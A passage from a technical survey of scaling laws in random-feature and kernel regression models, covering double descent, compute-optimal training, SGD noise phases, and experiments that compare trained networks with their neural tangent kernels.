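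The best ridge can be zero, however. In very wide networks, a positive ridge helps only if the noise exceeds a critical level relative to the signal. This is because the leftover part of σ already regularizes the network by adding a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as a ridge would.

Training the features can also remove the peak. *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) compared deep random-feature models with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. With noisy labels, both kinds of model had a peak when the number of examples varied. When the width varied, only the random-feature models had one, and only if they had a narrow layer. A plausible reason is that a trained narrow layer can align with the directions relevant to the target, while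 a random one permanently discards some of them. Nonlinear networks do show a peak in width in experiments, so this result cannot apply to them unchanged. In the same analysis, the leading correction to the infinite-width learning curve is identical for frozen and trained features, so a small deviation from the kernel prediction is weak evidence of feature learning.

### Power-law data

Inputs with equal variance in every direction produce a peak but no power law. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) combined random features with a power-law spectrum. They noted that the power law in the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images must stop at 3,072 eigenvalues, the number of input values per image. Multiplying the images by a larger random matrix adds only zero eigenvalues, but applying ReLU afterwards extends the power law up to the smaller of N and P.

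Nonlinear features are hard to analyze with such data, so Maloney and colleagues made the features linear and drew the data from a latent space of M Gaussian coordinates, where M exceeds both N and P and coordinate k has variance k^(−α). The N features are random linear combinations of these coordinates, and the target is another random combination of all M. The target's weights all have the same typical size, so coordinate k's contribution to the target's variance also falls as k^(−α), which makes β equal to α.

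Write m for the smaller of N and P, and R for the larger. Without ridge or noise, the effective ridge κ is the solution of

Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + κ) = m,

and the test error is proportional to

E ∝ m κ / (1 − m/R).

The numerator is the error caused by whichever of N and P is smaller. As in the kernel case, κ falls as m^(−α), so the numerator falls as m^(−(β−1)). The denominator produces the peak at N = P.

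Exchanging the number of features with the number of training examples leaves the error unchanged. The feature matrix is the product of a random weight matrix and a random data matrix. Both are Gaussian, and each captures only a limited number of random combinations of the latent variables. Having too few features therefore loses information about the latent space in the same way as having too few examples. Label noise breaks this symmetry because it enters only through the examples.

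When the ridge is tuned, simulations follow a simpler law,

E ∝ (1/N + 1/P)^(β−1).

Maloney and colleagues fitted this form to their simulations and did not derive it, though its constant comes from the exact solution. For the earlier worked example, with α = β = 1.5, P = 100 and a very large latent space, the two formulas give the following errors as a percentage of the target's variance.

| Features N | No ridge | Tuned ridge |
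|---|---|---|
| 33 | 37 | 29 |
| 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 90 | 150 | 21 |
| 100 | infinite | 20 |
| 110 | 160 | 20 |
| 200 | 29 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 15 |
| no limit | 14 | 14 |

Without a ridge, widening the network from 33 features to 110 makes it much worse than predicting zero everywhere. With a tuned ridge, the only visible effect of widening is that the error slowly approaches the 14% plateau set by the 100 examples, and reducing it further requires more data. If the product of N and P is fixed, the tuned law gives the lowest error at N = P. Maloney and colleagues offer the intuition that each additional example provides information about roughly one more mode, which the network needs one more feature to represent.

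This resembles the even split between model size and data in language models, but the resemblance depends on whether N is the number of features or the number of parameters. A two-layer network with N random features and d inputs has N times d frozen weights and only N trained ones. Treating each parameter as one feature is correct for the tangent kernel but an assumption for other models. The model also uses the exact regression solution, so it describes fully trained networks and doesn't include a limit on compute.

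### Where the power law stops

The latent dimension M determines where the scaling law ends. If N is larger than M and the labels are noiseless, the error falls abruptly to zero when P reaches M, since the examples then determine every latent weight. With noisy labels and no ridge, an error of M/(P − M) times the noise variance remains, as in the linear example above, and it falls as 1/P when P is much larger than M. After reaching the end of the spectrum, the error would therefore fall faster than before for a model whose exponent was below one, as in language models, and more slowly for one with a larger exponent.

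Maloney and colleagues propose looking for M in language data by fitting

E ∝ (1/N + 1/P)^(β−1) − (1/M)^(β−1).

In 2022 they saw no sign of it in published curves. Images and text are thought to vary along relatively few dimensions, but this need not impose a much earlier limit. In their simulations, the number of dimensions estimated from distances between neighbouring points depended on the spectral exponent and not on M, so data can look low-dimensional by that measure and still have a very long tail of learnable modes.

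### Two kinds of exponent

The formula without a ridge also explains why some measured exponents equal one and others are much smaller. If N is fixed and P is much larger, the factor 1/(1 − N/P) is close to 1 + N/P, so the gap between the error and its plateau shrinks as 1/P for any spectrum. The plateau itself falls as N^(−(β−1)), with an exponent that depends on the spectrum and the target.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) had already drawn this distinction for neural networks in general in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. They call the approach to a plateau variance-limited scaling. If the infinite-data limit exists and is smooth, the random variation between datasets and the excess error both shrink as 1/P. The same argument for wide networks gives a correction proportional to one over the width, or roughly one over the square root of the number of parameters in a deep network.

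Scaling is resolution-limited when either training examples or parameters are scarce and the other is effectively unlimited. Bahri and colleagues treat the data as points on a smooth surface of dimension q, which the model divides into small regions. Halving the diameter of the regions takes 2^q times as many examples or parameters. For a smooth target and an approximately piecewise linear model, this suggests that the error falls as a power of the scarce resource, with an exponent of about 4/q. Kernel eigenvalues lead to the same dependence on q, because the kernel's smoothness and the surface's dimension together limit how slowly the eigenvalues can decay.

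Both regimes appear, for data and for model size, in random-feature models on MNIST and in standard deep networks. The evidence for the geometric explanation is more mixed. Networks trained to imitate another network followed the 4/q rule, but the relationship was less clear for real image datasets. Merging the classes of an image dataset into broader ones did not change the exponents, but changing the images or adding noise to them did. This suggests that the inputs affect the exponents more than the details of the labels do, although a kernel's exponent β − 1 formally depends on both.

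### One equation for the peak and the power law

Two papers from 2024 put the ridge, the width and the data into one framework. With S(κ) for the sum of λ_k/(λ_k + κ) over all modes, the effective ridge obeys

δ/κ = (P − S(κ)) (1 − S(κ)/N).

At infinite width the last factor is one, and the equation reduces to the one for kernel regression. Without a ridge, one of the factors must be zero, so S(κ) equals the smaller of N and P. For a power-law spectrum, this gives the scaling law in the smaller of the two.

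At N = P both factors approach zero together, and the shortfall P − S(κ) becomes √(δP/κ) instead of δ/κ. If P = 100 and δ is a hundredth of κ, the shortfall is 0.01 of a mode at infinite width but one mode at N = P. The fit is extremely sensitive to small changes at this point, so the error peaks there and even a weak ridge has a large effect.

Atanasov and colleagues derived equations of this kind with free probability, a set of rules for multiplying large random matrices. In their account, randomly choosing examples and randomly choosing features each multiply the ridge by a factor greater than one. They also identified a regime in which the randomness of the features limits performance even though N exceeds P. In this regime, the finite-width correction can have an exponent other than one, so the 1/N rule for variance-limited scaling has exceptions when the target is spread unevenly over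 the modes.

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved the formula with error bounds for finite N and P. The proof requires the features to satisfy a concentration condition (roughly, that certain sums over them stay close to their averages), but it allows infinitely many eigenmodes. They checked the formula on real data and used it to find the smallest number of features that achieves the best possible rate on noisy power-law problems. A random-feature model can often match the full kernel's rate with far fewer features than examples.

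### Word frequencies as a spectrum

In text, a power-law spectrum could plausibly come from Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to i^(−α). In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) worked out the consequences for a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone.

An unrestricted bigram model stores a table of V² numbers for a vocabulary of V words. Enoch and Dohmatob instead give every word a fixed random vector of N numbers and train a linear map from that vector to a score for each possible next word. The map has only NV parameters. Their measure of performance is regret, the amount by which the squared training error exceeds that of the full table. If p_i is the frequency of word i, the calculation starts from

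N = Σ_i p_i/(p_i + ν).

This is the ridgeless equation for κ again, with word frequencies as eigenvalues and ν as the threshold. The model predicts well after words much more frequent than ν and poorly after much rarer ones. For P training pairs, the regret is approximately

A N ν + (1 − A)(V − N)/P,

where A is the probability that two independent draws of the next word agree. The derivation assumes that A is the same after every word and that even rare words occur many times. The last term arises because the full table memorizes chance fluctuations in the training text, which a narrower model cannot do. That part of the regret would not make predictions on new text any worse.

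If α is above one, the first term falls as N^(−(α−1)), matching the exponent β − 1 from the other models. At α = 1, it falls only as log(V/N)/log V. If α is below one, in the limit of a large vocabulary, widening the vectors barely helps until N is a sizeable fraction of V.

The measured exponents are 0.935 for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 0.944 for OpenWebText, a much larger collection of web pages. Both are below one, so the model does not predict a power law in width. With OpenWebText's exponent and its vocabulary of 50,257, vectors of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 numbers lose about 80%, 58% and 29% of the full table's improvement. The first tenfold increase in N lowers the regret by about a quarter and the second by half, so the curve bends downwards on logarithmic axes.

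Enoch and Dohmatob trained the model on subsets of both corpora, with several vocabulary sizes and widths, and the average regret closely matched the formula. The theory therefore predicts average regret for real word frequencies, including the irregular ones of web text. The results give much less support to the idea that Zipf's law alone explains how language models improve with size.

### Features that never appear in the data

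Rare words cause another problem when the dataset is too small to contain them. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) changed the latent data of Maloney and colleagues so that most coordinates are zero in most examples. Coordinate j is nonzero with probability j^(−(1+s)), and when it is nonzero, its square is j^(−(1+r)). One of their illustrations is the word "pheochromocytoma", the name of a rare tumour, which hardly ever occurs but is very informative when it does.

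For s above zero, the number of coordinates that appear at least once in P examples grows only as P^(1/(1+s)). With s = 1, a dataset of 10,000 examples contains about 177 of them. The data hold no information about the others, whatever the width of the model. The error then follows, up to constant factors,

E ≈ N^(−(1+s+r)) + P^(−(1+s+r)/(1+s)).

With s = 1 and r = 0.3, the exponent is 2.3 for model size and 1.15 for data. The peak also moves to where N matches the number of coordinates that the data contain. For 10,000 examples, this is a width near 177 rather than 10,000.

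For Gaussian data with the same variances, the exponent would be 2.3 for both resources and the peak would be at N = P. The covariance therefore no longer determines the learning curve, as it does under the Gaussian assumption behind the earlier formulas. Universality requires many examples to contribute to each direction, which does not happen for a coordinate that appears once or never.

Sous and Winer confirmed the linear theory in simulations, then added a ReLU after the random weights. With the ReLU, the fitted exponent for data was about 1.2, close to the linear prediction, but the exponent for model size was about 1.5 instead of the predicted 2.3. A version without sparsity had an exponent of about 1.5 for both. The asymmetry persists in a nonlinear random-feature model, but it is much smaller than the linear theory predicts.

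### Comparison with language-model laws

The 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues for model size N and data D has the form

L = [(N_c/N)^(a/b) + D_c/D]^b,

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants and a and b are the exponents for size and data. The tuned-ridge law of Maloney and colleagues is the special case a = b. The Chinchilla law instead adds two separate powers, as Sous and Winer's does.

The two forms differ most when one resource is plentiful. If both exponents are 0.35 and a model of fixed size is trained on ten times as much data as would balance the two terms, the loss is 3% above its plateau under the combined form, while the excess loss is 45% above its plateau under the sum of powers. For fully trained models, the variance-limited argument supports the combined form, in which the remaining error shrinks as one over the amount of data. Training runs far from the usual balance of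 model size and data would be the most informative test.

Measured exponents give little support to strong sparsity. If compute C is proportional to N times P, the sparse model's best size grows as C^(1/(2+s)). The exponent of about 0.50 found for language models requires s close to zero, while s = 1 would give 0.33. The model also requires a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues originally published exponents in that order, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, but the reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.35 and 0.37. Kaplan and colleagues had also found a larger exponent for data.

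The bigram model differs from all of these laws because its regret reaches zero at N = V and its curve is not straight before that. It also omits everything a language model learns from longer contexts, so a failure to match the measured law is only weak evidence against word frequencies being a contributing cause.

Another complication in the comparison is that language models usually train on each piece of text only once or a few times, so the amount of data also determines the number of training steps. A slow approach to the plateau might then reflect unfinished training, which formulas for the exact regression solution don't account for.

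## Training time and compute in the random-feature model

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) adds training time to the random-feature model to account for unfinished training. One can then calculate how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a wider model and longer training.

### A power law made of exponentials

The model is Maloney and colleagues' linear model, in which N features are random combinations of a larger number of latent coordinates. Here the coordinates represent the eigenmodes of an infinitely wide network's tangent kernel, and the N features represent the features of a finite network in the lazy regime. The random combinations are a simplifying assumption, because nobody knows exactly how a real finite network's features relate to the infinite-width modes.

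Gradient descent starts from zero weights and takes very small steps on the average squared error. Let v_k be the gap between the target's weight on mode k and the weight that the model currently gives it. Collecting these gaps in a vector v gives

dv/dt = −(AᵀA/N) (ΨᵀΨ/P) v,

where A holds the random weights that define the features, and Ψ holds the latent coordinates of the P training examples. With unlimited width, AᵀA/N becomes the identity matrix. With unlimited data, ΨᵀΨ/P becomes a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ_k. Each mode then evolves on its own: v_k shrinks as exp(−λ_k t), and the mode's share of the squared error shrinks as exp(−2λ_k t). For power-law eigenvalues and targets, the total error is

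E(t) = Σ_k k^(−β) exp(−2k^(−α) t).

Every term in this sum is an exponential, but the sum follows a power law. At time t, modes with eigenvalues well above 1/t have almost vanished from the error, and modes with eigenvalues well below 1/t have hardly changed. The boundary lies near mode t^(1/α), and the modes beyond it contribute the usual tail sum, so

E ∝ t^(−(β−1)/α).

Training time sets a threshold on eigenvalues at 1/t, much as limited data sets one at κ, but the cutoff is sharper. A mode whose eigenvalue is ten times the threshold retains 0.8% of its error in ridge regression, but only about two billionths under gradient descent. The strongest modes therefore never dominate the error, and the time exponent has no upper limit like the 2α in the data law.

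In the worked example with α = β = 1.5, the time exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as much training. If one unit of time is how long v_1 takes to shrink by a factor of e, the error is about 12% of the target's variance at t = 100 and 5.4% at t = 1,000.

### Width during training

After long training with unlimited data, the error levels off at a value proportional to N^(−(β−1)), where N is the width. The number of captured modes grows in proportion to N and as t^(1/α) with training time t, so when α is above one, it grows more slowly with training time than with width.

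To follow the error between the start of training and the plateau, Bordelon and colleagues used dynamical mean-field theory. This technique from statistical physics replaces the interactions among many variables with a few averaged functions of time. Two of these functions describe how limited width and limited data slow the learning of every mode. In the limit of long training, their equations reduce to the equation for κ. Early in training, the fraction of v_k that remains is approximately

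exp(−λ_k t) + ½ λ_k t² (Σ_j λ_j) (1/N + 1/P).

A narrow model thus learns more slowly from the start, by an amount that is proportional to 1/N and accumulates over time. In simulations with α = 1.25 and β = 1.5, the exponent depended on training time, with the gap between a finite model and the infinite-width limit shrinking as 1/N early in training and as N^(−0.5) at the end.

In the theory, a single wide model also has a lower error than an ensemble of narrow models with the same total compute. Averaging the narrow models' predictions removes the random differences between them, but all of them learn the weak modes too slowly or not at all.

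### The best division of compute

Suppose that every training step uses a fresh example, so that data never run out and compute is C = N t. Adding the limits set by time and width gives

E ≈ t^(−(β−1)/α) + N^(−(β−1)).

Extra steps are of little use once training has captured all the modes that the features can represent, and extra features are of little use before then. The two terms balance when t^(1/α) is about N, or t ≈ N^α. Substituting this into C = N t gives C ≈ N^(1+α), and hence

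N ∝ C^(1/(1+α)), t ∝ C^(α/(1+α)), E ∝ C^(−(β−1)/(1+α)).

Minimizing the sum exactly changes only the constants. The division of compute between training time and features depends only on α, because a steeper spectrum makes each additional mode slower to learn and so requires more training time per feature. The target exponent β affects only how much the error falls.

With α = β = 1.5, the optimal number of features N grows as C^0.4, the optimal number of steps t grows as C^0.6, and the error falls as C^(−0.2). If the compute budget C grows 32-fold, the optimal N grows fourfold, the optimal t grows eightfold, and the error halves.

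Bordelon and colleagues tested the rule on Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, that classified objects in CIFAR-5m images as animate or inanimate. The eigenvalues of the networks' tangent kernels at initialization fell as k^(−2.0), and the share of the target beyond the first k modes fell as k^(−0.15), so β is about 1.15. The formula then predicts an error proportional to C^(−0.05), which means that halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Linearized versions of the networks followed this prediction closely, while the same networks with trained features improved considerably faster.

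### How close this comes to Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should both grow as C^0.5, and the excess loss in the refitted law falls as C^(−0.18). The worked example divides compute slightly unevenly, and its error falls at a similar rate, as C^(−0.2). This similarity means little, since α and β were chosen for illustration.

The time law changes how to interpret the measured data exponent. A language model that sees each token about once takes more steps when it has more data, so its data exponent corresponds to (β−1)/α rather than the β−1 of fully trained models. Dividing the size exponent by the data exponent therefore estimates α. Hoffmann and colleagues' original size and data exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, imply α ≈ 1.2 and a best model size that grows as C^0.45. Bordelon and colleagues cite this small asymmetry between model size and training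 time as support for their model. But the reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, gives α ≈ 0.95 and reverses the asymmetry.

An exactly even division requires α = 1. The excess loss then falls as C^(−0.18) only if β ≈ 1.36. At α = 1 the sum of the eigenvalues diverges for an infinite spectrum, so this case is at the boundary of the range where the theory applies.

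The comparison shows that small exponents and a nearly even division can arise without feature learning, but not that they arise this way in language models. A model with two adjustable exponents can match two measured ones even if its mechanism is wrong. Model size is also measured in features here, rather than in parameters as in the measured laws, and the loss is squared error instead of the language-model loss. A stronger test would measure α and β from a language model's kernel before fitting any scaling law. The ResNet experiment did this for images, and the trained networks departed from the prediction.

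### Noise from stochastic gradients

The derivation so far assumes that each step follows the average gradient over all possible examples. Real training estimates the gradient from a small batch, which adds noise. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the same model under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with small batches of fresh examples, noiseless labels and a constant learning rate. In its equation, the expected error at each step equals the error of noiseless gradient descent plus what remains of the noise from all earlier steps. Each step adds noise in proportion to the error at that step. The solution closely matched simulated training at widths from 200 to 12,800.

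For α > 1 and up to constant factors, the error has four parts:

E ≈ t^(−(β−1)/α) + N^(−min(β−1, α)) + N^(−1) t^(−(α−1)/α) + t^(−(2α−1)/α).

They come from unlearned modes, limited capacity, distortion and gradient noise, in that order. Distortion appears only when β exceeds α + 1. It arises because random features scatter a small part of the strongest modes over many weak directions, where gradient descent learns it slowly. Gradient noise fades at the same rate as the error on a target with β = 2α, so when β exceeds 2α, training learns the target faster than it removes the noise.

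The capacity term here differs from that of Bordelon and colleagues, who let the width exponent rise to 2α. The exact solution for unlimited data supports the lower cap of α. In that solution, mode k keeps a fraction κ/(λ_k + κ) of its variance, which for strong modes is proportional to κ rather than κ². The difference matters only for targets with β above α + 1.

Each phase is a region of α and β in which a particular pair of terms determines the best model size. The phases are listed below, converted to the notation used here, with β above one throughout.

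| Phase | Exponents | Terms that balance at the optimum | Best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | α > 1, β < α + 1 | unlearned modes, capacity | C^(1/(1+α)) |
| Ib | α < 1, β < α + 1 | unlearned modes, capacity | C^(1/2) |
| Ic | α < 0.5, β > α + 1 | unlearned modes, capacity | C^((β−1)/((2−α)β+α²+α−2)) |
| II | α > 1, α + 1 < β < 2α | unlearned modes, distortion | C^(1−α/β) |
| III | α > 1, β > 2α | gradient noise, distortion | C^(1/2) |
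| IVa | 0.59 < α < 1, β > α + 1 | gradient noise, capacity | C^(1/2) |
| IVb | 0.5 < α < 0.59, β > α + 1 | gradient noise, unlearned modes | C^((β−2α)/((2−α)β+α²−3α)) |

Phase Ia reproduces the rule of Bordelon and colleagues, and gradient noise does not affect its exponents. In phases II and III, it is best to stop training when distortion begins to dominate and use the remaining compute for a wider model. A different training algorithm could change the optimum in phases III and IV, where gradient noise matters.

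Paquette and colleagues point out that the best size grows as C^(1/2) over a large part of this map, and they present this as theoretical support for the Chinchilla rule. Within that part, only phase Ib, where the error falls as C^(−(β−1)/2), allows an error exponent as small as the measured 0.18. The error falls faster than C^(−0.5) in phase III and at least as fast as C^(−0.29) in phase IVa. In phase Ib the eigenvalues fall so slowly that the analysis has to let the number of latent coordinates grow in proportion to N. The ResNet kernel and the image and superconductor kernels that Cui and colleagues measured all lie in phase Ia, where the division of compute depends on α.

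Simulations on the boundary between phases II and III gave an error exponent of 0.648, against a predicted 0.643. Two of Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting methods gave size exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, against a predicted 0.5. But Paquette and colleagues found that the measured exponents were still changing at scales that take a day on one A100 graphics processor. They take this as a warning about scaling laws fitted to experiments, because a curve can look straight over the measured range even if it is still bending.

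### Label noise in a single pass

Noisy labels add an error that does not fade as the model improves. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved upper and lower bounds for this case that agree up to constant factors. Their bounds hold for any finite width and number of examples, whereas Bordelon and colleagues rely on non-rigorous methods and large-system limits. Training makes one pass through the data, one example per step, and repeatedly halves the step size. For β below α + 1, the error in excess of the label noise is, apart from logarithmic factors,

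N^(−(β−1)) + t^(−(β−1)/α) + min(N, t^(1/α))/t.

The last term is the error from label noise, and it equals the number of learned modes divided by the number of examples. It helps explain why the scaling laws fitted to language models contain no term that grows with model size, even though classical statistics predicts that larger models fit more noise. In a single pass, training learns only about t^(1/α) modes however wide the model is, so features beyond that number add no further noise. Ridgeless regression trained to convergence lacks this limit, so extra features can add noise.

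Lin and colleagues describe the noise term as strictly smaller than the others. By their formula this is true for β < α, but at β = α, the case in their main theorem, the noise term and the term for the unlearned modes have the same exponent when the model is wide. In both cases the noise does not change the form of the scaling law, and the best model size still grows as C^(1/(1+α)).

Their simulations support both the predicted exponents and the bounds. With α = β = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for width and 0.34 for data, compared with predictions of 0.5 and 0.33. With α = β = 2, they were 1.07 and 0.49, compared with predictions of 1 and 0.5.

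For β between α and α + 1, noise would dominate at the usual step size. A smaller initial step, of order t^(α/β−1), restores the balance and gives a data exponent of (β−1)/β, the same as for kernel regression with noisy labels and the best ridge. Increasing the batch size is another common way to reduce noise. According to *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026), changing the batch size during training affects only the noise terms if the number of updates is fixed.

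### When to stop early

Kramp and colleagues train with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient over a fixed set of P examples and gives every weight small random kicks throughout training. A constant temperature T sets the strength of the kicks. Unlike the gradient noise in the noiseless-label model of Paquette and colleagues, the kicks don't fade as the error falls, so at some point further training does more harm than good.

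The first difficulty is that the modes interact. They are uncorrelated over all possible inputs, but they have chance correlations in any sample of P examples, so an error in one mode disturbs the others. Kramp and colleagues average over all possible training sets and show that, in a large system, each mode then follows its own equation. Without a ridge, the gap v_k shrinks at a rate of Pλ_k times a weighted combination of its present and past values, and random noise perturbs it. The weights, called the memory kernel, are the same for every mode and depend on how all the modes together respond to a disturbance. Modes that are slow to learn therefore delay the rest, even though each mode has its own equation.

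The error splits into a bias, which comes from what the model has not yet learned, and a variance, which comes from the fluctuating weights. The bias falls throughout training and the variance grows. For a weak ridge, strong noise and a random target with β = α, their sum is smallest at

t* = (α − 1)/(2αT).

With α = 1.5, the best stopping time is 1/(6T), so halving the noise T doubles it. It doesn't depend on the number of examples or the number of features. A rough calculation shows why. Each mode that has finished learning keeps fluctuating, which adds about T/P to the error, whatever the mode's eigenvalue. The mode being learned at time t has Pλ_k t ≈ 1, and learning it removes about λ_k = 1/(Pt) from the error. These two amounts are equal when t ≈ 1/T, because P cancels.

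The error at the best stopping time is roughly proportional to (T/P)^((α−1)/α), minus a correction of order N^(−(α−1)). In this formula, more data reduces the error only because the loss is a sum over examples, so the gradient grows with P while the noise stays the same. The formula is an approximation that ignores the slowing effect of the memory kernel.

In simulations with 100 features, 100 examples and α = 1.5, the full theory matched the error curves at several noise levels, and the simple formula matched the best stopping times. A stronger ridge limited the rise in error late in training but had little effect on the minimum error or when it occurred. Kramp and colleagues tested the formula for the minimum error in separate simulations with 1,000 features and several values of P. It was only approximately right because of finite-size effects.

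### Reusing the same examples

Even without added noise, training repeatedly on a fixed dataset creates a gap between the training loss and the test loss. Correcting the error at one training point changes the prediction at every point, including that one. This self-correction is proportional to K(x_μ, x_μ)/P, and a new test point does not receive it. After a short time t, the test loss therefore exceeds the training loss by about 2t Σ_k λ_k/P times the initial error. The exact formula of Bordelon and colleagues sums the self-corrections over all of training, weighting each by how much of its effect remains.

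The gap between test and training loss is proportional to 1/P at first, and later depends on P in a way that varies with the task. If the model has more features than examples, the training loss eventually falls exponentially to zero, while the test loss levels off at about P^(−(β−1)). Making the model wider then speeds up training but does little to lower this plateau. Bordelon and colleagues saw a related effect in transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Wider models always did better with 100 million tokens and no repetition, but could overfit with 5 million.

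Training can reuse a dataset many times before the data becomes the limiting factor. With noiseless labels, the threshold set by training time reaches the one set by the data when t is about P^α. At one example per step, this takes roughly P^(α−1) passes through the data, or on the order of 100 passes for 10,000 examples and α = 1.5.

Label noise shortens this period. In *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025), simulations with α = 2 and β = 1.5 used about P^(α/β) steps, or P^(1/3) passes. Below a threshold number of passes, reused examples worked as well as the same number of fresh ones. Substituting P^(α/β) steps into the time law gives an error that falls as P^(−1/3), compared with P^(−1/4) for a single pass. The improvement requires data to be scarce relative to model size, with P much smaller than N^β, and β to be smaller than α. For α = β = 1.5 with noisy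 labels, a single pass achieves the best exponent, and further passes could improve only the constant factor.

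## Experiments comparing trained networks with their own kernels

Every network architecture defines its own kernels, so researchers can compare a network with its kernels on the same data to measure what the network gains by changing its features. The ResNet experiment compared a network with linearized copies of it as compute grew. Other experiments vary the architecture, the amount of data or the width, and some track the kernel during training.

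### Accuracy on one dataset

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three architectures on CIFAR-10, all with ReLU units and trained on 45,000 images with squared error. One was a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units. The other two were convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. They were identical except that, before the output layer, one flattened its final feature maps into a vector and the other averaged them over all positions in the image, which is called pooling.

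In the base runs, the networks trained with a small constant learning rate and no weight penalty. "Tuned" runs could use a weight penalty, a large learning rate and early stopping. The kernels were the exact infinite-width versions of the same architectures. The last-layer kernel corresponds to training only the output layer, as in a random-feature model, and the NTK corresponds to training all layers. The following are test accuracies in percent, with the networks in the parameterization usually used in NTK theory.

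| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, base training | 46 | 61 | 81 |
| Network, tuned training | 55 | 77 | 82 |
| 64 base networks, averaged | 58 | 71 | 85 |
| NTK | 58 | 67 | 77 |
| Last-layer kernel | 59 | 67 | 78 |
| NTK, whitened images | 60 | 70 | 83 |

The base row is a little unfair to the networks, because every kernel had a ridge tuned on validation data. On unprocessed images, tuned networks still do worse than the kernels for the fully connected architecture but better for both convolutional ones. The fully connected networks fall short mainly because each one keeps some randomness from its initial weights, and averaging the outputs of 64 networks closes the gap. Averaging pooled networks increases their lead over the kernels. Whitening, which partly equalizes the variance of the images along their principal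 components, helps the pooled kernel most and brings it to within one or two points of the networks.

A kernel can lose the benefit of weight sharing, most clearly in the flattened architecture, which has no pooling. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so shifting an image shifts the layer's activations. At infinite width, this weight sharing has no effect on the output unless the network also pools. To test whether finite networks benefit from weight sharing, Lee and colleagues shifted the test images. A flattened network with 512 channels lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a network with 128 channels and a weight penalty lost it much more slowly. The researchers conjecture that networks can benefit from weight sharing only when they are far from the lazy regime.

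The last-layer kernel did about as well as the NTK, and often slightly better. Training the lower layers in the lazy regime therefore brought no clear advantage on these images, which gives some support for studying the simpler random-feature model.

A finite linearized network can do worse than the infinite-width kernel because its training is unfinished. After more than ten million steps, the linearized pooled network was still below 90% accuracy on its training images and reached only about 70% on the test set. Pooling makes the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalues about a thousand times greater, so the modes with small eigenvalues take extremely long to learn. Unfinished training may also account for part of the 28-point gap that Chizat and colleagues found for their linearized network.

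Randomly cropping and flipping the training images reversed the result for fully connected networks, whose accuracy rose to 69%, compared with 62% for the best kernel. However, the network was trained on new variants throughout, while the researchers fitted up to 50 kernel predictors to separate sets of variants and averaged them, because a single kernel matrix for all the variants would have been too large.

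### Scaling exponents

The accuracy at 45,000 images is one point on a learning curve and gives little information about the slope. Suppose a network's error falls as P^(−0.5) and its kernel's error falls as P^(−0.25), where P is the number of training examples, and both errors are 20% at 10,000 examples. With a million examples, the network's error is 2% and the kernel's is 6.3%. For every tenfold increase in the network's data, the kernel needs a hundredfold increase to reduce its error by the same factor.

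A gap in accuracy is much less serious when the slopes are equal. If both errors fall as P^(−0.35) and the kernel's is twice as large, the kernel needs about seven times as much data to match the network's error at every scale. Better preprocessing might remove this constant factor, but it would have to change the exponent to remove a difference in slopes.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found realistic settings in which finite networks had significantly better data exponents, meaning their test error fell faster as the training set grew, than both their infinite-width NTK and their empirical NTK at initialization. Kernels can therefore match the accuracy of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and come close to that of pooled convolutional ones, but they do not match the networks' exponents in these settings.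 The result does not cover every task, but it agrees with the ResNet experiment, where the exponents calculated from the initial kernel underestimated those of the trained networks.

Kernel learning curves are also hard to measure. For the pooled architecture, Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU-hours to compute one kernel for all of CIFAR-10. Rounding errors are another problem. They estimated that a kernel with eigenvalues falling as k^(−α) becomes unreliable beyond a dataset size proportional to

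(1/rounding error)^(2/(2α−1)).

When a kernel's eigenvalues decay faster, rounding error therefore becomes a problem at a smaller dataset size. With 32-bit numbers, this happened to the pooled kernel at about 10,000 images, so a learning curve that flattens there may reflect rounding error rather than generalization. "Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples" (Adlam et al., 2023) later extended kernel regression to datasets of this size, so slopes can be compared over a much wider range.

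### Kernels taken from trained networks

If the initial kernel is the problem, one could train the network for a while and use the resulting kernel. How well this works depends partly on when the kernel stops changing. In *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning*, Fort and colleagues (2020) described the empirical NTK as changing during an initial phase of training and very little afterward. Vyas and colleagues found instead that it keeps changing through most of training. They also pretrained the kernel on a fixed number of examples, but its exponent still did not reach the network's.

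A likely explanation is that a frozen kernel has fixed eigenmodes, so more data can only lower the threshold κ. In a network that trains on all the data, more data also improves the kernel. An early improvement in the features would then raise the frozen kernel's accuracy at every dataset size, but its learning curve would still not have the same slope as the network's.

The linear theory does apply to kernels of this kind. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, took kernels from pretrained networks and found that random-matrix formulas predict how well they generalize. The estimator they used, generalized cross-validation, dates from the 1970s, and it follows from the equation for κ. If S is the sum of the learned fractions, then

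test error ≈ training error / (1 − S/P)².

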